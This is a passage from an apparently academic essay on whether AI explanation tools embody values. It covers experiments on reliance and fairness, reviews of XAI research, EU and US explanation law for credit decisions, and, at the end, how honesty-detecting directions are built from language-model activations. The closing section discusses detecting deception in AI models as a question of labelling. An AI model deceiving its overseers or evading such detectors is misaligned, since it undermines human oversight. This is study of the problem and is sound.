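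The gendered words made decisions fairer by that measure, but only because participants shifted mistakes from women to men, not because they got better at finding mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues also found that people who rated the system least fair rejected 52% of its advice, compared with 31% for those who rated it fairest. Those who rated it least fair were no better at telling good advice from bad. Participants rated fairness after the task, so the experiment doesn't establish that a sense of unfairness caused the rejections.

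Both groups used LIME, which led people away from stereotypes when the model used gendered words and towards them when the model used job-related words. This experiment therefore gives no reason to think that LIME itself promotes equality or inequality.

Goyal and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. A chart of each input's influence helped people recognise the bias when it included gender, but not when it included only the university. With both versions, people who saw the chart judged fewer women likely to repay than people who saw only the advice.

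The chart also made participants more accurate, probably because the researchers had built their data so that women repaid less often. Someone who cares only about accuracy would call this an improvement, but someone who cares about equal treatment would call it a harm. As the instrumental view implies, the experiment can't show which standard to use.

The chart's effect also depended on what else people knew. When Goyal and colleagues disclosed the bias in the version with universities, people who had the charts judged more women likely to repay. A bank could therefore use the same chart to reinforce or reduce a model's bias.

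An experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues cite, is harder to reconcile with the instrumental view. Explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions even after the researchers removed both the explanations and the model's advice. If the explanations changed what people regarded as a good reason, they did more than serve values people already had. But the participants may simply have learned the model's pattern and assumed it was accurate.

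### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Most of these participants were members of the public, recruited online for tasks that were new to them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) came closer to professional practice, comparing eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews from fraud detection, credit and other fields. Only five of the 37 reviewers were professional fraud analysts, but many of the others knew machine learning well.

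The reviewers saw a risk score, a bar chart of the four most important inputs and short reasons generated from the chart. For comparison, the researchers left out the explanation in some reviews. Otherwise they kept the screen the same and changed only the value function, which determines how the tool handles missing inputs. Differences between the versions of the explanation therefore can't come from the layout or colours.

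None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a higher confidence rating with the explanation by the odds without it. The ratio was 1.58 for the conditional rule, 1.55 for a version based on counterfactuals and 1.49 for a comparison with the average case. If a reviewer had a 50% chance of giving a higher rating without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 would raise that chance to about 61%. The ratio was 1.02, almost no effect, for a version that draws the missing inputs evenly from a fixed range.

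The choice of value function, which can look purely technical, thus changed how sure people felt. Developers could not have predicted this from the usual tests of explanation quality, because good scores were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. For example, reviewers were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few inputs, although developers often assume that people prefer such explanations.

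Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that these tools may cause automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because the accuracy estimates are imprecise. With the conditional rule, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly be anywhere from about a third lower to more than 40% higher than without an explanation. Reviewers who gain confidence but not accuracy may also have been too unsure of themselves to begin with.

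### Does any design favour trust over scrutiny?

Explanations made people less critical in some tasks and more critical in others, such as the law-school questions, so the experiments do not support the general claim that explanation tools favour trust over scrutiny. The claim is more plausible for particular designs. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers kept the advice the same and changed only the explanation, for example by replacing a one-sided argument with arguments on both sides. But each of these comparisons comes from a single research group and a few tasks.

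A defender of the instrumental view can treat such results as side effects. A drug can make people drowsy without containing a preference for sleep, and a doctor who wants an alert patient can prescribe something else. Similarly, a bank that wants its staff to question a model can choose explanations that give reasons for and against its output. This reply works if embodied values depend on designers' intentions, but it is less convincing on Klenk's account, because a format can make checking harder without anyone intending it.

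Side effects can also shape which tools people adopt. Suppose the bank asks its staff which explanations they find most helpful and buys the tool they rate highest. It would choose one-sided arguments if their ratings matched those that Palod and colleagues collected, although people were better at rejecting wrong answers when they saw both sides. Shu and colleagues cite a similar 2021 finding by Buçinca and colleagues that people gave their lowest ratings to the form of decision support that helped them most. A bank could therefore end up with a tool that discourages scrutiny even though nobody there wanted that.

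The side-effect reply does not apply to the model that Shu and colleagues retrained, because the training was meant to improve decisions. People chose that goal, which fits the instrumental view, but the training built it into the model that writes the explanations. Later users would get explanations shaped by that goal and its equal weighting of both kinds of mistake, without having chosen either.

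Whether favouring trust matters morally depends partly on who the mistakes harm. In the exam experiment, a participant who misjudged an answer lost a 25-cent bonus. When a fraud analyst wrongly trusts a model, a customer may be unable to pay for something. The experiments on reliance tested people who use advice, not people affected by the resulting decisions, so they can't establish that a design favours institutions over customers. To test that, researchers could give the same explanations to analysts defending a decision and customers contesting it, and measure which group the explanations helped more.

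## What reviews and interviews show about the people who build and use these tools

Experimenters usually start with a finished explanation and measure its effects. Those effects depend partly on what the tool's builders decided earlier, such as whether to design it for a bank's analysts or its customers. Researchers have reviewed builders' papers and interviewed builders to study how they make these decisions.

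### How much ethics is in the papers

Papers on explanation tools often mention that AI should be ethical. Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024), in *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, examined how much ethical analysis such papers contain. In June 2023 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term such as "explainable AI" with one such as "ethics" or "moral". They found 410, removed duplicates, non-English papers, papers from before 2016 and papers that weren't peer reviewed, and read the remaining 237 in full. Most discussed explainability and ethics separately, and only 77 stayed in the final pool.

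The reviewers gave each paper two scores from 1 to 5, one for the depth of its ethical discussion and one for how central ethics was to it. They also noted whether it referred to a specific ethical theory or framework, then gave it one of five grades.

| Grade | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mentions ethics in passing | 29 (38%) |
| B | Discusses values such as fairness without analysing them thoroughly | 21 (27%) |
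| C | Analyses ethical questions systematically but does not link them to the design of a tool | 12 (16%) |
| D | Proposes a tool informed by ethics but does not fully justify the connection | 9 (12%) |
| E | Makes a thorough ethical analysis part of a tool's design | 6 (8%) |

Almost two-thirds of the papers got an A or a B. Most of these mention ethics only in the abstract or introduction, as a reason to care about explainability in general, and never connect ethics to the method they propose. Six papers got an E, including Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's proposal to base recourse on the capability approach.

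Nannini and colleagues call the common pattern "ethics-acknowledging" research. They warn that it oversimplifies ethics and that the resulting tools may not have the moral effects their builders intend. They want builders to say which ethical theory they are applying and what it implies for their particular system and its users.

These percentages cover only papers that used an ethical term where the search would find it, so the share of all explainability papers that analyse ethics is probably much lower. But the search terms did not include "fairness", so the reviewers could have missed a careful paper on unequal recourse that never used a word like "ethical". They acknowledge that grading involves judgement, and their rules allowed them to give borderline papers the lower grade.

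Papers also need to name a theory to get a grade of C, D or E. Robbins's 2019 paper on explicability is a sustained argument about when people need explanations. Nannini and colleagues include it in their pool but don't list it under any of those grades, so it must have received an A or a B. A low grade therefore doesn't always mean the author thought little about ethics.

### What silence about ethics can show

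These figures don't support either side of the debate, because the grades describe papers and not tools. A defender of the instrumental view could say that builders write little about ethics because their work is technical and the moral decisions belong to someone else, while a defender of the value-laden view could say that the silence hides values builders would rather not discuss. But how much a paper says about ethics doesn't show whether its tool carries values, just as a cookbook's recipes can be healthy or unhealthy whether or not it mentions health.

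The same is true of explanation tools. A programmer who knows no moral theory can follow Sundararajan and Najmi's suggestion to compare applicants only on things they can change, which could help people who were refused a loan. Another programmer could discuss Sen's theory at length and still keep a default setting that gives applicants the wrong target.

How much the silence matters also depends on what it takes for a tool to embody a value. Kroes and van de Poel hold that the makers' intentions count. If they are right, the silence is weak evidence that the makers had no moral aim, and so that the tool embodies no moral value. If intentions don't count, as on Klenk's account, the silence is not evidence about the tool's values.

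Studies of how people respond to a tool would be more useful, but they are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 included terms suggesting an evaluation with people, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported one. A keyword search can miss some studies, and some of the other papers may describe methods meant only for developers. Still, so few of these papers offer evidence about a tool's effects on people that it is hard to defend a general claim that the tools are neutral or that they are biased.

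Researchers could test whether ethical analysis improves tools by comparing how many real options refused applicants get from recourse methods in low-graded and high-graded papers.

### Building for other experts

Some critics base their case on how builders choose, design and test their tools. In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) draw on research that two of them did on explanation tools for medical images. They argue that the field has drifted from its ethical purposes, always in ways that suit technical experts.

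A 2020 study by Bhatt and colleagues found that most organisations using explanation tools used them to help engineers debug models, not to inform the people affected. In 2024, Okolo and Lin interviewed 12 practitioners who worked on AI for social good in the Global South. Many of those who had used explanation tools said their main motive was to help get their papers published.

Explanations that suit engineers can be useless to others. Jin and colleagues describe a study in which neurosurgeons saw heat maps marking the areas of brain scans that most affected a model's grading of a tumour. One surgeon compared this to asking which part of a car makes it move and getting a picture of the dashboard with a little red on the accelerator and several other controls. Anyone can see that a highlighted area in a photograph of a bee is a leg, but a doctor looking at a scan also needs to know which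 feature of the highlighted area mattered.

The study also measured the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons. With the model's predictions, they became about as accurate as the model, which was right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. After seeing one, the surgeons were as likely to change a decision for the worse as for the better.

The most important of the four examples concerns how builders test their tools. They often measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person would expect. Jin and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and colleagues in which 62 of 181 papers used this measure, more than used any other. Suppose a model gives a wrong diagnosis. One tool highlights the tumour, which makes the diagnosis look sound. Another highlights an empty corner of the scan, which would warn the doctor. The first explanation scores higher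 because it is more plausible, even if the second is more accurate.

A builder who chooses between designs by plausibility may therefore end up with the more reassuring one without meaning to. This supports the value-laden view because it shows how a preference for trust over scrutiny can enter a tool during development. It doesn't establish how many finished tools reflect that preference. Jin and colleagues propose that builders should instead reward explanations for exposing a model's errors. They have proved that a person and a model can do better together than either can alone if explanations reliably indicate when the model may be wrong.

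Jin and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is the technical sector's unchecked power. They recommend that builders ask whom each design choice serves and whom it could put at risk. But they chose the four examples themselves, and engineers may test tools on colleagues because colleagues are nearby, which would explain the pattern more simply. Jin and colleagues could reply that power often works by making some choices easier than others. That may be true, but it makes their diagnosis hard to test, since almost any convenient choice would seem to confirm it.

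Dhar and colleagues also worry about unequal knowledge. Of the six families of explanation method they list, only counterfactuals suit patients and customers, while four suit developers. Institutions often give the people affected enough information to comply with a decision but too little to challenge it. Dhar and colleagues recommend that organisations record each method's assumptions and let users report misleading explanations. They have not tested these recommendations in a real organisation.

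Unequal knowledge is unfair when a patient lacks information needed to question a diagnosis and the hospital could easily provide it. It is not always unfair, since a patient may have no use for a map of a network's internal components.

### A bias that an average can hide

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, reject the idea that technical specialists can detect and interpret algorithmic bias largely on their own. Feminist philosophers of knowledge argue that people's social position affects what they notice, and that society may lack the concepts to describe what a marginalised group experiences. A team of specialists from similar backgrounds may therefore not know which biases to look for.

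Huang and colleagues trained a hiring model on invented data and tested it on 120 invented applicants. Ten were Black women, whose average qualifications matched those of the other groups. The model treated Black men, white men and white women alike but rejected all ten Black women, compared with 72% of applicants overall.

They then ran SHAP and averaged the size of each input's share across all applicants. Race and gender seemed to matter very little compared with relevant experience and willingness to work night shifts. Small shares often arise by chance during training, so a team could have dismissed those for race and gender as noise and approved the model.

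The averaging is part of the problem. If gender's share were 0.24 for each of the ten Black women and zero for everyone else, it would average only 0.02 across all 120 applicants. SHAP also gives race and gender separate shares, although the model penalised only the combination. The same difficulty arose with the invented bank that requires both a permanent contract and a guarantor.

Huang and colleagues averaged the shares within each group and found that race and gender had much larger shares for the Black women. They connect this check with the history of intersectionality, the idea that someone can face discrimination because of a combination of characteristics. In 1974 General Motors dismissed every Black woman at its assembly plant in St. Louis. A court rejected the women's discrimination claim because the company still employed white women and Black men. The legal scholar Kimberlé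 Crenshaw discussed the case in 1989.

This example partly supports the instrumental view. SHAP produced the same numbers for each applicant in both analyses, and the researchers saw the bias only when they asked a better question. A table of rejection rates by race and gender would also have alerted them to the problem, without any explanation tool.

But the summary chart is not neutral in its effects, because averaging over everyone makes it harder to see the mistreatment of a small group, whether the reader works for the employer, a regulator or a campaign group. Huang and colleagues say that averaging isn't one of SHAP's own assumptions, but that teams can hardly avoid it when they have thousands of applicants. They add that confirming the bias conclusively would take a method that can change race and gender together, which SHAP currently cannot do.

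Because the data are invented, the example shows that averaging can hide a bias, but not how often it does. Huang and colleagues want builders to use several methods and to involve people from marginalised groups in designing them. In their example, however, the technical team finds the bias after learning about the history of intersectionality, so specialists can evidently learn to check for a known kind of bias. They need other people's experience more when nobody has yet described the bias.

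### What medical ethicists require

Doctors are among the main intended users of explanation tools, and ethicists have argued at length about whether clinical AI must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) is a systematic review of reasons, which collects arguments instead of experimental results. It covers 44 peer-reviewed articles, selected from 1,662 documents, that took a position on AI systems that support medical decisions.

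Seventeen articles call for explainability as a general requirement, and three of these accept only models that people can read directly. The other 27 reject a general requirement, although ten of them say the need for explanations depends on context, such as how much harm a mistake could do.

Freyer and colleagues sort the arguments into nine kinds in favour of the requirement and eleven against. Two of the nine are only replies to objections. The other seven appeal to some further good, such as accountability, informed consent or the detection of bias. Opponents often want the same things but propose other ways to get them, including clinical trials, regular audits, a second opinion from another doctor and telling patients about a system's risks.

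Both sides therefore mostly treat explanations as a means to other ends, and disagree about whether those ends require them. This somewhat supports the view that a duty to explain derives from other duties. The support is limited because an article that valued a patient's understanding for its own sake could have been classified under a heading such as autonomy.

The articles also draw opposite conclusions from the same weakness in the tools. Several opponents argue that post hoc explanations create false confidence, so hospitals should rely on testing instead. The three articles that accept only readable models agree about the weakness but conclude that hospitals should stop using opaque models.

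The count of 27 to 17 is an unreliable measure of expert opinion. Kempt and Nagel co-wrote three of the 27 articles, one of them with Freyer, and Durán has an article on each side. Freyer and colleagues excluded articles that discussed explainability without stating what they required. Only one person screened the documents, a method that can miss up to 13% of the relevant ones, according to a study they cite. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the dispute as unresolved, partly for lack of data, and notes that most of the discussion lacks detail about particular forms of explanation and their uses.

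### Explanations that help people object

Outside medicine, much of the debate concerns people who want to challenge a decision. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), asking about explaining and contesting decisions by public bodies. Each expert sorted 40 cards, which named ways to explain or contest a decision, into groups of their own choosing. They also discussed an algorithm that the French welfare agency uses to detect fraud, considering first the position of a claimant under suspicion and then the agency's.

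The experts often put the cards about explanation into a single group, with a title such as "transparency". They split the cards about contesting decisions into several groups, such as appeals, corrections, audits and court remedies.

Schmude and colleagues draw on the interviews to distinguish descriptive information, about how a system works, from normative information, about the rules and reasons behind its decisions and its use. In the loan example, a feature attribution is descriptive, while the bank's reasons for its formula would be normative.

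Schmude and colleagues classify practical measures in the same way. They class explaining an individual result as descriptive information for one person, and a public discussion of a system's values as normative information for a community. One expert said a descriptive explanation does not justify a decision as "correct, accurate, and legit".

A tool such as SHAP can help a claimant discover that a welfare agency has recorded the wrong income, but it is much less useful to someone who accepts the facts and objects to the rule. If the agency gave claimants nothing else, they would find it easier to challenge the facts than the rule. The agency would be responsible for that imbalance, because its officials could state their reasons in an ordinary letter.

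The experts also described cases in which explanations would do little good. An agency may have designed a system to punish claimants, or may investigate vulnerable people far more often than others. It may also make filing a complaint so difficult that people need help to do it. An accurate explanation of one claimant's score would not change any of these policies. The experts thought people had a better chance of changing them by acting together.

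Schmude and colleagues found some of the experts through their own contacts. They interviewed nobody as a welfare claimant, so the experts could only imagine what someone accused of fraud would want to know. The experts gave more direct evidence about how officials think. One who had helped write the European Commission's AI principles recalled that the group adopted explainability even though it "wasn't really possible 100%", partly because it was important for contesting decisions. Others worried that this purpose would be lost as lawmakers, standards bodies and public agencies each interpreted the requirement in their own way.

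## What the law fixes and what it leaves to the tool

Some people already have a legal right to an explanation, whatever philosophers conclude about the moral duty to give one. When a bank runs SHAP to comply with such a law, the law sets the tool's purpose, which fits the instrumental view. But a law can require an explanation without specifying what it must contain. Schmude and colleagues note that European legislation leaves open whether an organisation has to explain a whole system or a single decision, and whether it must do so before or after making the decision. Where the law doesn't settle these questions, whoever picks the method has to.

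### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by computers without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example. Companies may still make such decisions in some circumstances, such as when the person consents. The person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Under Article 15, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

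A lender cannot avoid these rules just by buying its scores from another company. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what the information has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the agency added nothing, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

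CK went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

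The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", a point lawyers had disputed because the word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's introductory recitals. The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula on its own does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step.

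An explanation can be hard to make both accurate and intelligible. The expert's list would have helped CK check the agency's work, but she might not have understood it. The agency's own account was easy to understand, but the Austrian court saw clear signs that it was untrue. A simple approximation of a complex model, such as LIME produces, can also be easy to understand but inaccurate if it fits the model badly. The CJEU did not specify how closely an explanation has to match the model, or how a company should measure this.

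### What the bank would have to tell its applicant

The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and several are true of the refused applicant in the loan example. The CJEU gave no rule for choosing among them, so the bank's distance function would determine which one the applicant gets.

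The judgment is more definite about the purpose of the explanation. Wachter and colleagues had several aims for counterfactuals, and these aims can call for different letters. The CJEU says the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. People must also be able to tell which of their data the company used.

This would help the woman described earlier, whose bank deducted 5 points because of her sex. A letter that only advised her to earn more would probably be unlawful because it would hide the deduction. Without the ruling, the tool's builder could have decided whether to mention the deduction.

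The CJEU also limited companies' power to withhold information as a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the question in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case. In the earlier example, a bank's choice between a detailed letter and a vague one depended on how much weight it gave to secrecy. Under the ruling, the bank no longer has the final say on that weight, but it still writes the first letter, and most applicants probably never take the matter further.

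### One explanation for the bank and another for the applicant

The GDPR gives its right to the person affected by the decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates duties to two groups. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them and of the system's role in it. The Act treats creditworthiness scoring as high-risk, so a bank that bought a credit-scoring model would be entitled to enough information from the provider to interpret the scores. If the bank then made a decision that seriously affected an applicant, it would have to explain the decision and the model's role in it if the applicant asked.

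A tool can be good enough to meet the developer's duty to the bank under Article 13 but not the bank's duty to the applicant. A chart that compares the applicant with the average may show a loan officer that the model is reacting to a short time in the job. But the chart does not show the applicant whether the officer followed the model automatically or reconsidered, which is part of the system's role in the decision. The bank can learn that only from its staff and procedures. A developer who designs a tool purely to satisfy Article 13 has little legal reason to think about applicants, because the bank has the duty towards them.

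Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not, since it extends to cases where a person decides with the help of an AI system. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give people the same right.

Few lenders have had to meet these duties so far. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment to the Act had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 will apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, from August 2, 2028. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is in a separate chapter that was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, whose main rules have not yet taken effect.

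### Two lawful reasons for the same refusal

American credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders have 30 days to tell applicants about a decision. If they refuse credit, they must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes the aims as making credit decisions more transparent and helping protect applicants. Unlike the GDPR right, the duty covers decisions by loan officers as well as by software.

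The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. Lenders may not leave out a principal reason, even if it would puzzle the applicant. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

These requirements rule out some uses of explanation tools. As the postcode example showed, the conditional version of the Shapley value can give a share to an input that the model never reads. A lender that listed such an input would be giving a reason that played no part in its score. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing applicants only on things they can change, but this could leave out a principal reason because the applicant can do nothing about it. A lender that adopted the method out of kindness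 might therefore break the rule.

The CFPB gives lenders much more freedom in how they choose among accurate reasons. It requires no particular method but describes two that it accepts. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

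At the invented bank, these two methods give different main reasons for the refusal. The refused applicant falls short mainly on time in the job when compared with the average applicant, but mainly on income when compared with applicants who just passed. Two inputs can be ranked in only two ways, and an accepted method supports each, so the CFPB's test excludes neither ranking and the bank could lawfully give either reason as the main one.

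The bank could mention both reasons. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. Lenders that use many inputs have to leave some out. If a lender scored eight factors and listed four, the two methods could produce lists with no factors in common.

The letter can also be very brief, because the CFPB does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant had moved too recently. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Under that model, an applicant with one year and an applicant with six could both receive the reason "length of employment", although waiting would help only the first.

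The commentary also doesn't require lenders to tell applicants which group they were compared with. Under the introduction to the full *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a lender that follows the commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability. It can therefore choose whichever accepted comparison is cheaper to run, without having to consider which is more useful to applicants.

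Lenders have to treat applicants alike. For example, the CFPB says it is unlawful for a lender to give men more comprehensive information than women in a similar position. But a method used for everyone can still serve some groups worse, as Cavus and Yardimci found with one way of searching for counterfactuals. The law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. Such a method would probably now be harder to challenge under Regulation B. The duty to give reasons is not among the main changes Cooley lists.

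### The withdrawn guidance on AI

For about three years, lenders also had guidance from the CFPB that dealt directly with AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered the duty to give reasons when a credit decision comes from a complex algorithm. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms if none of those reasons accurately and specifically described why they had refused someone.

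The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and lists them in *Withdrawn Guidance*. In *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the CFPB did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The CFPB withdrew them mainly because it now prefers not to issue guidance, and it left open the possibility of reinstating some.

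Lenders that use AI have the same duty as before, because it comes from the regulation, and the official commentary still requires accurate reasons. The CFPB may also have issued new guidance on how that duty applies to AI. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026), who runs a company that sells risk-management tools, reports that Circular 2026-03, issued on May 5, 2026, says lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific, accurate reasons, even if nobody can interpret the model. However, the number and subject are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have meant that one. The withdrawal of the 2023 circular doesn't affect the invented bank's choice between income and time in the job, because that circular dealt with inaccurate reasons and both of the bank's reasons are accurate.

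### Whose choice is it?

These laws give the instrumental view considerable support. Legislators and judges decided who is entitled to an explanation and what it is for, and they required it to be accurate. The American duty dates from the 1970s, long before SHAP. A clerk adding up points on a paper scorecard would have faced the same choice of whether to compare a refused applicant with everyone or with people who just passed. The choice therefore seems to be part of explaining a refusal, with or without software.

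But if a company sells 300 lenders a program that compares applicants with the average by default, it makes a choice for all of them that the CFPB left to each lender. The lenders can change the setting, but they have no legal reason to check it, since the letters are lawful either way. The reasons given to a refused applicant would then depend partly on a programmer's decision that neither regulators nor the lender had considered.

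The law permits that decision, but whether it was a moral one depends on how often the two comparisons produce different reasons, and on whether the programmer knows that one of them tends to mislead applicants.

### Would more detailed rules help?

Even if the CFPB accepted only one comparison, lenders could still have a choice that changes the main reason for a refusal. Suppose it required them to use applicants "at or slightly above" the pass mark, the words it already uses for one of its methods. The invented bank would have to decide what "slightly" means. If it included only applicants with exactly 10 points, who average (7, 3), the main reason would be income. If it included everyone with 10 to 12 points, and this larger group averaged (5, 6), the refused applicant would be 2 units short on income and four years short on time in the job, so the main reason would be time in the job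 again.

The regulator could define the range too, but it would also have to say when lenders should calculate the averages. The commentary currently lets them do so while developing a scoring system or while using it. If the bank's customers had grown richer between development and use, the two sets of averages could lead to different reasons.

Complex models raise a more serious difficulty, because both of the CFPB's methods assume that an applicant has a separate score for each factor. The invented bank has such scores, since it adds points for income to points for time in the job. A neural network gives one score for the whole application, so a lender needs a tool such as SHAP to divide it up before comparing anything. The lender then has to choose a value function and decide how many times to run the program, and the commentary contains no guidance on either choice. The requirement of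 "substantially similar" results doesn't help much, because the accepted methods produce no results for such a model until somebody has made these choices.

A regulator could in theory close all the gaps by publishing a program and requiring every lender to use it, but officials would have to make the same choices when they wrote it. One advantage is that borrowers could object to a bad default before anyone used it, since the CFPB normally invites public comments before it adds an interpretation to its commentary. On Lazar's account, officials may also have the authority to make these choices when a software company does not. But one program would have to suit very different lenders, and a comparison with the average applicant is more useful at some banks than at others. The program might also fit new kinds of model badly, and officials would need to keep revising it.

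For simple models, legislators could require lenders to send applicants the formula and the pass mark, so that nobody would need to select a main reason. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, so the invented bank's one-line formula, with a short explanation, might well satisfy the court. But this doesn't work for a model with thousands of weights.

For those models, regulators could test what an explanation enables people to do, and let lenders use any attribution method that passes. The CJEU has already named contesting a decision as the main purpose of an explanation. A regulator could plant errors in invented loan files, give volunteers the lender's letters and count how many errors they found. The regulator would still have to decide how many is enough and which errors to plant. A test built around mistyped incomes would reward letters that help people correct their files, but might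 pass a letter that didn't help someone who thought the lender's rule was unfair.

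## What changes when tools read the inside of language models

Companies that build large language models use explanation tools on their own models, often before releasing them. At that stage, no refused applicant is waiting for an explanation. The developer trains the model, usually builds the tool, reads the results and decides what to do about them.

The tools also measure different things. Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, and the share attributed to income, for example, has no moral meaning until somebody gives it one. A tool that reads a model's internal activity may be designed to detect deception or honesty, which are already moral concepts. If any explanation tool has ethical content, a dishonesty detector seems a likely example.

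### How a direction comes to stand for honesty

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in layer after layer until it predicts the next word. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction among these numbers. To find a direction for honesty, they collect honest and dishonest answers, average the model's activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then score a new answer by how far its activations lie along that direction. The simplest cut-off between honest and dishonest scores is halfway between the two averages.

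Suppose each answer has only two activations. The honest answers average (2, 1) and the dishonest ones average (0, 1), so the direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new answer has activations (0.5, 2). To score it, the researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results, which gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1. The midpoint scores 2, so the new answer falls on the dishonest side.

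However, half of the dishonest examples were white lies, such as praise for a dull poem, and these averaged (0, 3). The other half were attempts to cheat somebody and averaged (0, −1). A second team thinks white lies are neither honest nor dishonest and leaves them out of both groups.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Label for white lies | Dishonest | Neither |
| Honest average | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
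| Dishonest average | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Direction | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Score of the midpoint | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the new answer | 1 | 5 |
| Verdict | Dishonest | Honest |

Both teams have the same model, new answer and method. They disagree only about whether a white lie is dishonest. This is a moral question, and whoever labelled the examples answered it before anyone calculated anything. A team could try to avoid the question with a factual rule, such as counting an answer as dishonest whenever it contradicts what the model says in reply to a plain question. Anyone could then apply the labels without making a moral judgement. But a team that calls the result an honesty detector is still claiming that the rule defines honesty.

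The labels don't guarantee that the direction matches anything in the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must also use that information, so that it does its task worse if researchers remove it. And researchers must be able to insert the pattern and make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. A direction that only reflected the length of the dishonest examples might meet the first condition and fail the others.

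These tests can reveal a bad detector, but they can't show which of the two teams is right. A model trained on a lot of human writing may well distinguish lies in general from lies told for gain, so both directions could pass. The tests would then show that the model represents two properties, and people would still have to decide which one to call dishonesty.

### Methods that need no moral labels

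Some methods, such as the sparse autoencoders described at the beginning, don't need labelled examples. They split a model's activity into simpler elements, which people name afterwards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that even this method rests on the theory that only a few concepts are active at once and that they combine by addition. That theory could be wrong, but it doesn't obviously favour anyone's interests.

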